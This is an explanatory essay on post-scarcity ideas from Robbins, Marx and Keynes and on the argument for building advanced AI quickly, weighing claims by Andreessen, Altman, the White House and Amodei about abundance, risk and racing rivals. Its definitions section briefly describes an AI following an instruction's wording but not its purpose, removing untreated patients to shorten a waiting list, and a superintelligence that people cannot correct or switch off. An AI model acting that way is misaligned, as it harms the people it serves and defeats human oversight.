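# Post-scarcity utopia as a reason to build advanced AI quickly, and the risks of pursuing it

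## What abundance, post-scarcity and utopia mean

Post-scarcity is a hypothetical state of society in which most goods and services cost so little to make that everyone can have them without working. Socialists, economists and science-fiction writers have argued over versions of it since the nineteenth century. Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the idea. Some AI company leaders, investors and philosophers say that advanced AI could end material want, cure most diseases and greatly lengthen life. Many of them add that the world should build it soon because each year of delay prolongs poverty and illness. Critics reply that building it in a hurry could end in catastrophe, and they doubt that the abundance would reach everyone even if it didn't. Much of the disagreement depends on what "abundance" includes, which people often define very differently.

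### Scarcity and abundance

Economists call something scarce when it is limited and has alternative uses, whereas in everyday speech the word just means rare. Their usual definition goes back to the British economist Lionel Robbins, who set it out in 1932 in *The Subject-Matter of Economics*, the first chapter of a book on the nature of the discipline. Robbins started from a man living alone who wants more income and more leisure than he has. He can spend each hour on only one of them, so he has to give up some of the other. Manna from heaven may have been rare, Robbins wrote, but it wasn't scarce in this sense if nobody could trade it or keep it for later, because there was no choice to make about how to use it. Air isn't scarce either. It has many uses, but there is so much of it that breathing some leaves enough for all the others, so economists call it a "free" good.

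Robbins also insisted that scarcity is not limited to material objects. The time of a schoolmaster or an opera dancer is scarce in the same way that potatoes are. So is one's own time, because a person who wants to be both a philosopher and a mathematician may not live long enough to do both well. No machine can entirely abolish the scarcity of time, so "post-scarcity" has to mean something narrower than the end of all scarcity.

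A good is abundant when it is so cheap to produce that nearly everyone can have as much of it as they want. This is a less strict condition than being a free good in Robbins's sense, because making an abundant good can still use up small amounts of resources. A society is post-scarcity in the weak sense if abundance covers basic needs and people need not work to meet them. In the strong sense, abundance extends to most produced goods and services, which are free or nearly free, again without anyone having to work for them.

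Four ordinary goods show how far apart these definitions lie.

| Good | Abundant in a rich country today? | Must it be abundant for the weak sense? | And for the strong sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A web search | Yes | No | Yes |
| A hip operation | No | Yes, if basic needs include health care | Yes |
| A beachfront house | No | No | The building, but not the site |

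Tap water in a rich city is so cheap that hardly anyone drinks less to save money, though it is not a free good, since the pipes, pumps and engineers could all do other work. In a village without a safe well, water is scarce, so a claim of abundance is incomplete without a place. Web searches are also abundant for the people who use them. Each query takes some electricity and computer time, yet people search as often as they like without thinking about the cost. The weak sense leaves web search out because a person can live decently without it.

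The hip operation takes a surgeon, an anaesthetist and an operating theatre for hours that another patient could have used. A public health service may provide it free, even to a pensioner who last worked twenty years ago. That is still not abundance, because operations remain scarce and patients have to wait for them instead of paying. Taxes can give people access to something without work long before anybody has made it cheap to provide. Making the hip operation cheap would require a substitute for the surgeon's time, which is the sort of thing optimists about AI hope it will provide.

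Even strong post-scarcity covers only what people or machines can produce. Robots might one day build a beachfront house very cheaply, but they can't add much coastline. Part of the house's appeal may also be positional, meaning that it depends on other people not having one.

### Marx and Keynes

Abundance has a specific role in Karl Marx's theory of communism. In 1875 German socialists drafted a common programme that promised workers the "undiminished" proceeds of their labour. Marx replied in *Critique of the Gotha Programme* that no society could do this. It would first have to set aside part of what it produced to replace worn-out equipment, expand production and insure against disasters, and then to provide for administration, schools, health services and people unable to work. Workers would share the rest according to the labour they put in. Each would receive a certificate for hours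 worked and exchange it for goods from the common stock that had taken the same amount of labour to produce.

Marx thought this was an improvement on capitalism but still flawed, because a stronger worker would earn more than a weaker one, and a worker with many children would have less per head than a worker with none. He considered these defects unavoidable in communism's first phase. Society could adopt the rule "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" only in a "higher phase", once wealth flowed "more abundantly" and work had become something people wanted to do. People would still work in that phase, but no longer merely in order to live.

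John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, envisaged a similar future but expected it to arrive without a revolution. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published at the start of the Great Depression, he argued that the slump was obscuring a much longer rise in productivity. He predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. Because growth compounds, this would take only modest annual growth, about 1.4 per cent for a fourfold rise and 2.1 per cent for an eightfold one.

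Keynes's bolder claim was that people could satisfy their absolute needs, the ones we feel whatever our neighbours have, and would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer. He allowed that relative needs, which we satisfy only by rising above our neighbours, might be insatiable. If the world avoided major wars and large population growth, he thought the "economic problem" might be solved, or nearly so, within the century.

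Keynes thought people were so used to striving that they would be miserable with nothing to do. He proposed his famous fifteen-hour week, worked in three-hour shifts, to share out the remaining work and keep them content. Readers often mistake it for a calculation of how much work production would need from everyone. He looked forward to the age of leisure with some dread, and judged from the idle rich of his day that most people would handle it badly.

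### How the forecasts turned out

Keynes was right about income. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found in *The 15-Hour Week* (2021) that Britain's real output per person in 2011 was 5.15 times its 1931 level, with almost two decades of the forecast still to run. Econlib's *Some Questions on the Intriguing Twentieth Century* puts the American figure for 2022 at 7.3 times the 1930 level, and Avenir Suisse's *Keynes, AI and the Punch Clock* puts the Swiss rise at about sixfold.

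Keynes was wrong about hours, at least on the usual measure. A fifteen-hour week comes to 780 hours a year. British men worked about 2,500 hours in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011, a fall of a little over a quarter, where Keynes had expected more than two thirds. Crafts argues that the weekly figure misses most of the change because people took their leisure at the end of life. A twenty-year-old man could expect under five years of retirement in 1931 and more than sixteen in 2011. Total waking hours outside paid work over a lifetime rose by 58 per cent. Keynes made no lifetime forecast, but Crafts calculated that a fifteen-hour week would have meant a rise of 53 per cent, assuming retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts predicted in the 1930s.

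This only partly vindicates Keynes. Some of the extra time went on housework, and leisure rose by about 42 per cent, compared with the roughly 56 per cent that Crafts thinks Keynes would have expected. The figures also cover only men. Over the same period, the share of married women in Britain with paid jobs rose from about 10 per cent in 1931 to 49 per cent in 1971, so the free time of whole households must have grown by less than men's did.

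The worldwide record looks much the same. WID.world's *Past and future trajectories for labour hours, productivity, gender inequality* (2025), a summary of research at the World Inequality Lab in Paris, puts average working time at about 3,200 hours a year in 1800 and 2,100 in 2025, while output per hour rose from roughly €0.70 to €16 at constant prices. On these figures, a worker who kept to the hours of 1800 would now produce about €51,000 a year instead of about €34,000. The researchers estimate that people took 35 to 40 per cent of the productivity gain as free time and the rest as more output. They credit much of the fall in hours to trade unions and working-class parties, which suggests that higher productivity made shorter hours possible but was not enough to bring them about.

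Crafts reviews several reasons economists have offered for why people kept working so much even as their countries became five or seven times richer. New products create new wants, and people try to keep up with their neighbours. A higher wage also makes time off more expensive, because workers give up more pay for each hour they take. Crafts adds that people have to work to save for a long retirement. These explanations have different implications for AI. If high wages keep people at work, machines that drive wages down would remove that reason, though workers might not welcome the lower pay. If new wants are the cause, people in a richer society may just want more before they feel they have enough. We can't tell from the twentieth century which matters more, because employers needed human workers throughout it.

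### The post-scarcity writers of the 1960s and 1970s

By the 1960s some American writers thought that this need was about to end. The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of academics, writers and activists, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum that March about "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, described linked machine systems that a few people at computers could run and that would practically repair themselves. The committee believed that such systems had "almost unlimited productive capacity", and that the real difficulty was sharing out what they made. Most people got their income from a job, so if machines took the jobs, people would be unable to buy what the machines could easily produce. The committee therefore asked that everyone have a right to an adequate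 income, whether or not they worked. An economy like this would be post-scarcity in roughly the weak sense.

The reasoning about jobs and income was sound enough on its own terms, but there was little evidence that the end of work had arrived. The Ad Hoc Committee pointed to unemployment that had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent, and to output per hour growing at more than 3.5 per cent a year between 1961 and 1963. Growth at that pace doubles output per hour in about twenty years, which is impressive but far from unlimited. The committee also expected no significant job creation in the private sector, but American companies added tens of millions of jobs over the following decades. This doesn't rule out a later technology doing what the committee feared, but it shows how easily intelligent people can mistake a few years of strong productivity growth for the end of work.

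The American anarchist Murray Bookchin wanted much more than a guaranteed income. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, Bookchin (1971) wrote that humanity stood on the "threshold of a post-scarcity society", meaning that the technology existed but capitalism stopped people from using it properly. He thought defining post-scarcity as a large quantity of goods was as absurd as defining a living organism as a large quantity of chemicals. For him, the term also had to cover the kind of life those goods supported, including freedom, security and self-expression. He had a point, because few people want abundance for its own sake, but his definition builds a social philosophy into the term. The narrower economic meaning lets people ask whether a machine makes hip operations cheap without first agreeing on how everyone should live.

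### Utopia as a plan and as a direction

A utopia is an imagined society far better than any that has existed. Some people treat it as a plan, deciding what the finished society looks like and then judging each action by whether it brings that society closer. Others use it as a guide to what would count as an improvement. They judge each step by its own results and expect to revise their idea of utopia as they go.

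Bookchin leans towards treating utopia as a plan, though he did not work out the details. He held that the coming revolution and the utopia it created "must be conceived of as wholes" and had to change every area of life, so the parts could not be adopted separately. He admitted that his list of features (no private property, no state, goods according to need, rotating work) gave only the anatomy of a free society.

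Keynes's vision is a very clear example of a direction. He expected the change to come gradually, as larger and larger groups of people escaped economic necessity, and meanwhile recommended only "mild preparations", such as practising the arts of life. He also warned against sacrificing more important matters to the economic problem. The philosopher Karl Popper's attack on utopian politics applies far more to plans than to hopes like this. Promises about AI include both hopes and plans, sometimes from the same person, and a vague hope for a richer world can become a plan once somebody sets a deadline.

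### Three terms from the AI debate

In Keynes's account, humans made the inventions and machines put them into practice. In the current promise of abundance, machines would do the inventing as well. This promise usually depends on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A superintelligence would outdo the best chemists, engineers and managers at their own jobs, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster can only play chess.

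Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. Instructions alone are not enough, because a system may follow their wording but not their purpose. For example, a system told to shorten the waiting list for hip operations could do so by removing untreated patients. An aligned system may still behave badly, because the people whose intentions it follows may intend harm.

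An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could come from a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed few people. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Researchers who fear an existential catastrophe from AI mostly worry about a misaligned superintelligence that people cannot correct or switch off.

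## The argument from abundance to rapid development

Advocates of building AI quickly usually make their case in pieces. Put together, it has five premises:

1. Advanced AI can produce abundance.
2. People in general would share in it and be better off.
3. Each year of delay forgoes large benefits.
4. The risk of going fast is acceptable, or waiting would not reduce it enough.
5. If careful developers hold back, worse ones will build it.

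Therefore, development should be fast.

Someone can accept a few of these claims and reject the rest. Much of the public debate about AI is between people who agree that it could produce abundance but disagree about the claims that follow.

### Why the conclusion needs the first four premises

If engineers can never build a surgical robot that does the hip operation for the price of a haircut, or anything like it in other fields, premise 1 fails and there is no abundance to hurry towards. If they can, the patient may still be no better off. The company that owns the robots might charge what surgeons used to charge, and another machine might have taken the patient's job in the meantime. So the argument also needs premise 2.

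Premise 3 turns a reason to build AI into a reason to build it soon. These reasons differ because some delays do no harm. If hospitals would not install surgical robots until 2040 either way, patients would gain nothing from engineers finishing the design in 2030 instead of 2031. The two reasons are easy to confuse because people who think a technology will be wonderful tend to want it at once.

Without premise 4, the argument would justify rushing towards any large enough prize, however dangerous. The case for waiting depends on how much it would reduce the risk, as well as on how big the risk is. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if developers go fast, and one more year of safety work would cut it to 2 per cent. That reduction may well be worth a year of forgone benefits. If the chance is instead 20 per cent and no amount of work would lower it, waiting gains nothing. That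 rules out building slowly, but never building may still be better than building fast.

If delaying advanced AI by a year lowers the probability of catastrophe by *d*, a catastrophe would destroy something worth *V*, and the year's forgone benefits are worth *B*, then the delay is worthwhile when *d* × *V* is greater than *B*. People who agree on the facts can still disagree on the timing, because *V* is far larger for someone who counts future generations than for someone who counts only people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a much more detailed model of this decision.

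### What the premise about rivals adds

The first four premises concern what would be good for the world, while premise 5 concerns what one company or country should do given what the others will do. It rules out the option of nobody building advanced AI. It also supports the claim that waiting is useless, because a careful developer who waits may give the lead to a careless one.

Premise 5 can't replace the others, though. If rapid development would be a disaster whoever did it, rivals' pursuit of it is a reason to try to stop them, and only a doubtful reason to join them. Someone can accept premise 5 and still want the whole field to slow down. At most, the premise gives a careful developer a reason to stay ahead of the nearest careless one, which may require much less than going as fast as possible.

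### Who asserts which premises

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the most sweeping version of the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a milder one in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* followed a month later. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, wrote mostly about the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

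| Premise | Andreessen | Altman | White House | Amodei (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can produce abundance | Yes, for all physical goods | Yes, given good governance | A "golden age", but no end to scarcity | Yes, if humanity handles the risks |
| 2. People would share in it | Yes, through markets | If access is wide | Yes, for Americans | Only with taxes and giving |
| 3. Delay forgoes large benefits | Yes, it costs lives | Hardly argued | Yes, because a rival may win | Hardly argued |
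| 4. The risk is acceptable, or waiting would not help | Dismisses the risk | Depends on solving alignment | Assumes so, with monitoring | Good odds with care; stopping is unworkable |
| 5. Worse developers would build it | Yes, autocracies | Not mentioned | Yes, foreign competitors | Yes, other companies and autocracies |

Andreessen's manifesto now seems dated, but it describes the harm from delay more starkly than any of the others. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He wanted intelligence and energy to become so cheap that all physical goods would cost as little as pencils. He attached no safety conditions to this, and listed "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for a "demoralization campaign" against technology.

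He therefore counted the lives that AI might save but not those it might end, as Fortune (2023) pointed out the next day. Its reviewer also doubted that anyone was seriously proposing to slow down AI in science and medicine. This is a fair challenge to premise 3 in general, because a government could restrain the most powerful general systems and still let hospitals use AI to read scans.

Andreessen relied on markets to spread the benefits. He cited an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces. That figure is an average over past innovations, so it does not show how a worker who loses a job would fare. Andreessen did not promise post-scarcity. He thought that human wants were infinite, so job growth could continue forever, and that a universal basic income would turn people into "zoo animals". In practice,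 he asked for freedom from regulation and many nuclear power stations. His firm invests in technology companies, so his interest was financial as well as principled.

Altman attached more conditions. He predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with both, and good governance, people could theoretically have anything else, though he mentioned governance only in parentheses. He proposed first solving the alignment problem, by which he meant robustly guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term. He then wanted to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

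Read strictly, Altman's first step removes most of the case for hurrying, since nobody had such a guarantee in 2025 and nobody has one now. But his essay puts alignment before the wide distribution of superintelligence, and he never wrote that OpenAI should wait to build it until alignment was solved. He opened by announcing that "the takeoff has started". Readers who want caution and readers who want speed could both be satisfied with the essay, which makes it hard to hold him to the condition.

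Altman didn't ask for a particular law or sum of money. But his vision implies a great deal of investment, because he expected data centres and robots to help build more of themselves, and the cost of intelligence to fall to roughly the cost of the electricity behind it. He mostly wanted patience from the public, along with an early conversation about what limits to set. He accepted that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but thought that growing wealth would let societies consider policies they could never afford before. He didn't name any of these policies, so premise 2 depends on decisions that other people have yet to make.

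### Governments and the golden age

The White House's Action Plan promised "a new golden age of human flourishing", with new drugs, materials and sources of energy, and a higher standard of living for all Americans. To achieve this, it called for lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and more electricity, and summarised its infrastructure policy as "Build, Baby, Build!" It told federal agencies to find and repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and proposed limiting AI funding for states whose laws might make the money less effective.

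They called for "constant vigilance" against theft, misuse and unforeseen dangers, and they planned research into how to control AI systems. They treated this as work to do alongside rapid development, whereas Altman at least put alignment first in his list.

The officials also changed the argument by replacing "people in general" with Americans and making the golden age a reward for winning a race, so that the main danger of delay was that someone else might win. They were more confident than Altman about workers, writing that AI would complement Americans' work instead of replacing it. But they weakened the case for haste in their section on adoption. They wrote that the bottleneck was the "limited and slow adoption" of models and tools, not necessarily a shortage of them, and gave health care as an example. If so, patients would gain more from hospitals learning to use existing systems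 than from a developer releasing the next one a year sooner.

Officials have made the promise of abundance most directly in medicine. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prioritizes Harnessing American AI Innovation* (2025), a fact sheet on an order about childhood cancer, presented AI as a way to "unlock" cures. Two months later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) announced a plan to give AI developers and scientists access to federal data and computers. It said that research that once took years could take weeks or months, and in the same passage that the country had to "win and stay ahead in the AI race". Better use of health data doesn't require a race to superintelligence, and it is much easier to argue for, since hardly anyone is against curing childhood cancer.

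### A promise attached to a warning

Amodei described the benefits of AI, including much faster progress in biology, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In January 2026 he explained that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which both accelerationists and AI safety advocates had "oddly" failed to do. He expected the coming years to be "impossibly hard" and hoped that enough people would stand on principle even against their own economic interests. People are more likely to do that for something they want than out of fear alone. He also thought that prophecies of salvation were as unhelpful as prophecies of doom, so the inspiring picture had to be concrete.

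From the start, he described the good future as one for a civilization "where the risks had been addressed", and he listed five groups of risks: AI systems turning on people, terrorists using AI to kill, dictators or companies using it to seize power, economic disruption, and unforeseen side effects. He was much less confident than Andreessen that markets would spread the gains widely. He could imagine AI and chip companies earning about $3 trillion a year and individuals owning trillions, and he thought the response would have to include progressive taxation and large gifts from the rich. He also asked for controls on chip exports to autocracies and for "limited rules" on AI companies while evidence about the dangers accumulated.

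In January, however, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI development "fundamentally untenable". He described a trap in which AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilization can hardly restrain it. If he is right, the promise of abundance, which he has done as much as anybody to describe, is part of the danger because it draws everyone into pursuing AI.

Eight months later he changed his mind about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He made the case for premise 3 forcefully, writing that his own father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But he concluded that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Progress since the summer had alarmed him, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei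 says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) quotes him as calling it a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

So Amodei still accepted that AI could bring abundance and that delay does harm, but he rejected the conclusion because he no longer accepted premise 4. As a further reason, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and inspect their systems, so it isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, more time helps as long as developers use it well. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei still asserted, without much argument, that AI would turn out great if everyone did their jobs. The complaint seems fair, because developers may be able to lower the risk without being able to lower it enough.

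### Motive, justification and advertisement

A vision of abundance serves as motivation when it leads people to work or make sacrifices for a goal, as justification when a speaker uses it to argue that other people should accept a risk, and as advertising when its main effect is to attract investors, customers, recruits or political favours. One essay can do all three. Even a sincere vision can be advertising, since many founders believe what they tell investors and customers.

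One way to test whether a vision justifies a policy is to ask whether its supporters would still want the policy without the vision. The Action Plan does poorly on this test. President Trump's opening statement called it "a national security imperative" to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and a government with that aim would want fast development even if AI never cured a disease. Andreessen's argument depends more on AI's promised benefits, because his charge of murder makes no sense unless AI would save lives.

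Advertising is easier to detect by comparing what someone tells different audiences, especially by checking whether they still state the conditions when money is at stake. Anthropic provided a test in the autumn of 2026, when it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Zachary Basu, 2026) reported that a leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) reported that the later public filing contained the same warning.

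That is some evidence against pure salesmanship, though less than it seems, because companies list dangers in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. He thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. This is the reading of one commentator who worries about AI more than most, but it is the right kind of comparison to make.

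Other critics have looked at who gains. Quartz called the January essay "a positioning statement" that presented Anthropic as the one company openly worried about a gold rush it was helping to lead. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company calling for a slowdown was currently winning and was telling investors about a $30 trillion market. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leader stay ahead. Altman's conduct is also hard to interpret. According to Basu, he said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", while the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

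The most convincing evidence of sincerity would be a developer giving up its lead because one of its own conditions had failed. But premise 5 implies that this would be pointless, since a worse company would take the lead instead. A sincere believer in premise 5 and a cynic who finds it convenient will therefore behave alike when the stakes are highest. Smaller sacrifices are more informative if they make sense regardless of what rivals do. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others to do the same, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Amodei and his co-founders have also pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. If they keep the pledge, it will be good evidence that they care about sharing the gains, though it has no bearing on whether building advanced AI quickly is safe.

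### Would worse developers build it anyway?

The case for premise 5 begins with how widely the means of building AI have spread. Amodei argued in January that building it takes little more than data and a great deal of computing power, so if one company held back, others would build the same thing "nearly as fast". He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Anthropic has given this as a reason for its own existence. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, the company calls its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. Amodei's later point about dice strengthens the case, because if the risk depends on how people build AI, it also depends on who builds it.

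The bet succeeds only if rivals are close behind and would do worse, and if the careful developer's presence improves the outcome by more than the extra competition harms it. Rivals are fairly clearly close, but the other conditions are less certain. Anthropic hoped that competing on safety would start what Amodei calls a "race to the top", but by September 2026 he had concluded that this was not enough. So having a careful company at the front hasn't made the race safe, though the bet may still have been right, since things might have gone worse without Anthropic.

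Stefan Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questioned who counts as worse. He agreed that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. The last question is the hardest for premise 5, because if the main danger is that nobody can control the system, it makes little difference which country builds it.

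A more general objection is that everyone in a race can make the same argument. According to Lawfare, Amodei left OpenAI because he feared that it didn't take the dangers seriously enough. People at OpenAI can think the same of another company. American officials say it about China, and Chinese officials could easily say it about the United States. They can all be right that their rivals would carry on without them, but they can't all be the most careful developer. If each speeds up as a result, the others have more evidence that nobody will wait, so premise 5 may be true mainly because so many people believe it.

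A verified agreement could break this circle, though how easily depends on what the developers want. In a simple case, two developers each choose to go fast or slow. The table gives one developer's score for each outcome, where higher is better; the other developer's scores are symmetric.

| | The rival goes slow | The rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| The developer goes slow | 4 | 1 |
| The developer goes fast | 3 | 2 |

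If the rival goes fast, the developer does better by going fast too (premise 5), because its payoff is 2 instead of 1. But if the rival goes slow, the developer does better by going slow, because its payoff is 4 instead of 3. Both would prefer that they both go slow, and they race only because neither trusts the other. Inspectors who could show each side that the other was keeping its promise to go slow would be enough to end the race.

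If the 3 were a 5, winning alone would be better than a shared slowdown, and each developer would want to go fast whatever the other did. Inspectors could still catch a cheat, but someone would also have to impose a penalty larger than the one point gained by cheating.

Which of these is closer to the truth depends partly on how dangerous people think superintelligence is. A developer gains a great deal by getting there first if it expects to end up owning most of the world economy, but nothing if it expects superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers. The companies show some signs of the more hopeful case. Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slower pace, although they give up nothing by approving of a slowdown that hasn't started. Governments look harder to persuade, since one that wants "unchallenged" dominance has more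 or less announced that it would rather win alone.

In January Amodei thought agreement with authoritarian countries was out of reach, because he saw no "meaningful enforcement mechanism". Yet he also proposed to slow those countries by denying them chips and the machines that make them. If governments can control who buys chips, they can also start counting them, and large data centres are difficult to hide, which would give inspectors a starting point. Inspectors would still have to work out what the chips were computing without learning the owner's secrets, and better methods would let developers do more each year with the same hardware. Amodei expected chip controls to work for only a few years, until the countries they targeted could make their own chips. A treaty based on counting chips would face much the same deadline unless its members also opened their chip factories to inspection.

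So far the companies have agreed to much less. At the White House in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start". An accord like this may catch some careless mistakes, but it gives no company reason to believe its rivals will slow down.

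Rivals within one country don't need a treaty, however, because their government can bind all of them at once. Amodei recognised this in January when he proposed a "common legal framework" for companies in democracies. His proposals in November included evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law of that kind would address the fear that a careless domestic competitor will win. The fear of foreign rivals would remain, but even that doesn't call for maximum speed. Amodei's plan was for the democracies to build up a lead and then "spend" it on building AI more carefully. If they were a year ahead, they could use most of that year for safety work and still finish first.

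## How advanced AI is supposed to produce abundance

AI could make goods cheap by discovering better ways to produce them, or by doing the work itself. Advocates usually expect both. They hope that faster research will bring new medicines, materials and sources of energy, and that robots will then produce these in enormous quantities. How cheap things become, and how soon, depends mostly on the steps that AI can't speed up.

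### Faster research

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, predicted that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That period would begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he thought might be as early as 2026 or much later. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment or human assistants. Its developer could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed, which Amodei called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

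Even a country of geniuses would be more useful for some jobs than for others. To explain why, Amodei borrowed the economists' idea of a marginal return, which is the extra output from adding a little more of one input while the others stay the same. An air force with a hundred planes and fifty pilots gains a lot from one more pilot, but once it has a hundred pilots, another adds almost nothing unless it also gets more planes. The "marginal returns to intelligence" are the extra progress on a task from putting more or better thinking into it. Amodei listed five things that can limit this progress, as a shortage of planes limits the air force.

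The first limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells don't divide faster when a more intelligent researcher studies them, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists already have more theories than their accelerators can test, and Amodei doubted that superintelligent physicists would do much better without a bigger accelerator. The third is complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, tiny measurement errors grow so quickly that a vastly better computer extends the forecast only slightly.

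People are another constraint. The law requires clinical trials, patients refuse treatments they distrust, and governments are slow to change. Amodei cited nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but that regulation or misplaced fear held back. Finally, the laws of physics set limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

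Amodei thought only physical laws were absolute limits. Given time, he thought, AI could find ways around many of the others, for instance by developing cell cultures to replace slow experiments on live animals. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expected slower progress because he thought human imperfections, laws and institutions would get in the way more than Amodei expected. The LessWrong post *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* makes the opposite complaint, that nobody can confidently rule out ways to speed up or circumvent most of these obstacles. The two complaints are compatible because Cowen was writing about the pace of progress, while the post is about what is eventually possible.

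### Where the figure of 50 to 100 years comes from

Amodei estimated that biologists make about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of progress in biology. He guessed that AI could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence was that a few scientists make them repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists had known of CRISPR, which turned out to be part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it.

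Amodei's examples are good evidence that biologists overlook things, but much weaker evidence for his tenfold estimate, because he chose them with hindsight. CRISPR was once one of many odd features of bacteria, and nobody knows how many of the others a cleverer biologist would have spent years studying without result.

He was open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but "very skeptical" of 100 years in one. Both views follow from the difference between how much research gets done and how long each result takes. AI could run a thousand projects at once, but each would still need several rounds of experiments, one after another. So biology could produce ten times as many treatments per decade without producing any particular treatment ten times sooner, and patients who are already ill mostly care about how soon theirs arrives.

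Clinical trials are often the longest step in developing a drug. Amodei argued that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 1,500 patients per group to detect a rise in survival from 50 to 55 per cent. Detecting a rise from 50 to 95 per cent takes only about twenty per group, though researchers would want more to check for side effects. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and Amodei thought about a year from start to finish was realistic for drugs that work very well. A year is much less plausible for drugs against ageing, because their benefits take decades to appear. Researchers would first need reliable early signs that a person was ageing more slowly.

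If all this worked, Amodei expected doctors to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, and perhaps double the human lifespan. He was less sure about the economy, where human constraints matter more. His "dream scenario" was growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, which he said would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in five to ten years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 a person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,000 after ten, so the region would reach China's present level only after about ten years.

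### Robots that build robots

A cure or a better battery still has to be manufactured, and Altman imagined robots doing this work. People would make the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". Those robots would then dig and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories. They would also make more robots, which could build chip factories and data centres.

A growing firm eventually needs more workers, and the supply of people grows slowly. Robots that make robots would remove this limit. If a million robots and their factories could double in number every year, there would be about a billion robots after ten years. If doubling took five years, there would be four million. The doubling time therefore matters far more than the size of the first batch, and it depends on whichever mine, factory or power station takes longest to build.

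Automated construction is also why Altman expected intelligence to cost little more than electricity. Companies that run AI systems now pay for chips, buildings and staff as well as power. If robots mined the materials and made the chips and buildings, there would be no wages at any stage, and most of the remaining cost would be energy. Altman put the average ChatGPT query in 2025 at 0.34 watt-hours. At ten US cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys the electricity for about 29,000 such queries, and a task that used a thousand times as much electricity as one query would need about three cents' worth.

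Advanced AI is supposed to make the surgeon's judgement in a hip operation almost free. The patient would still need an implant, an operating theatre and a machine that can safely cut into a living person. Low costs also don't guarantee low prices, so they don't determine who would receive the gains.

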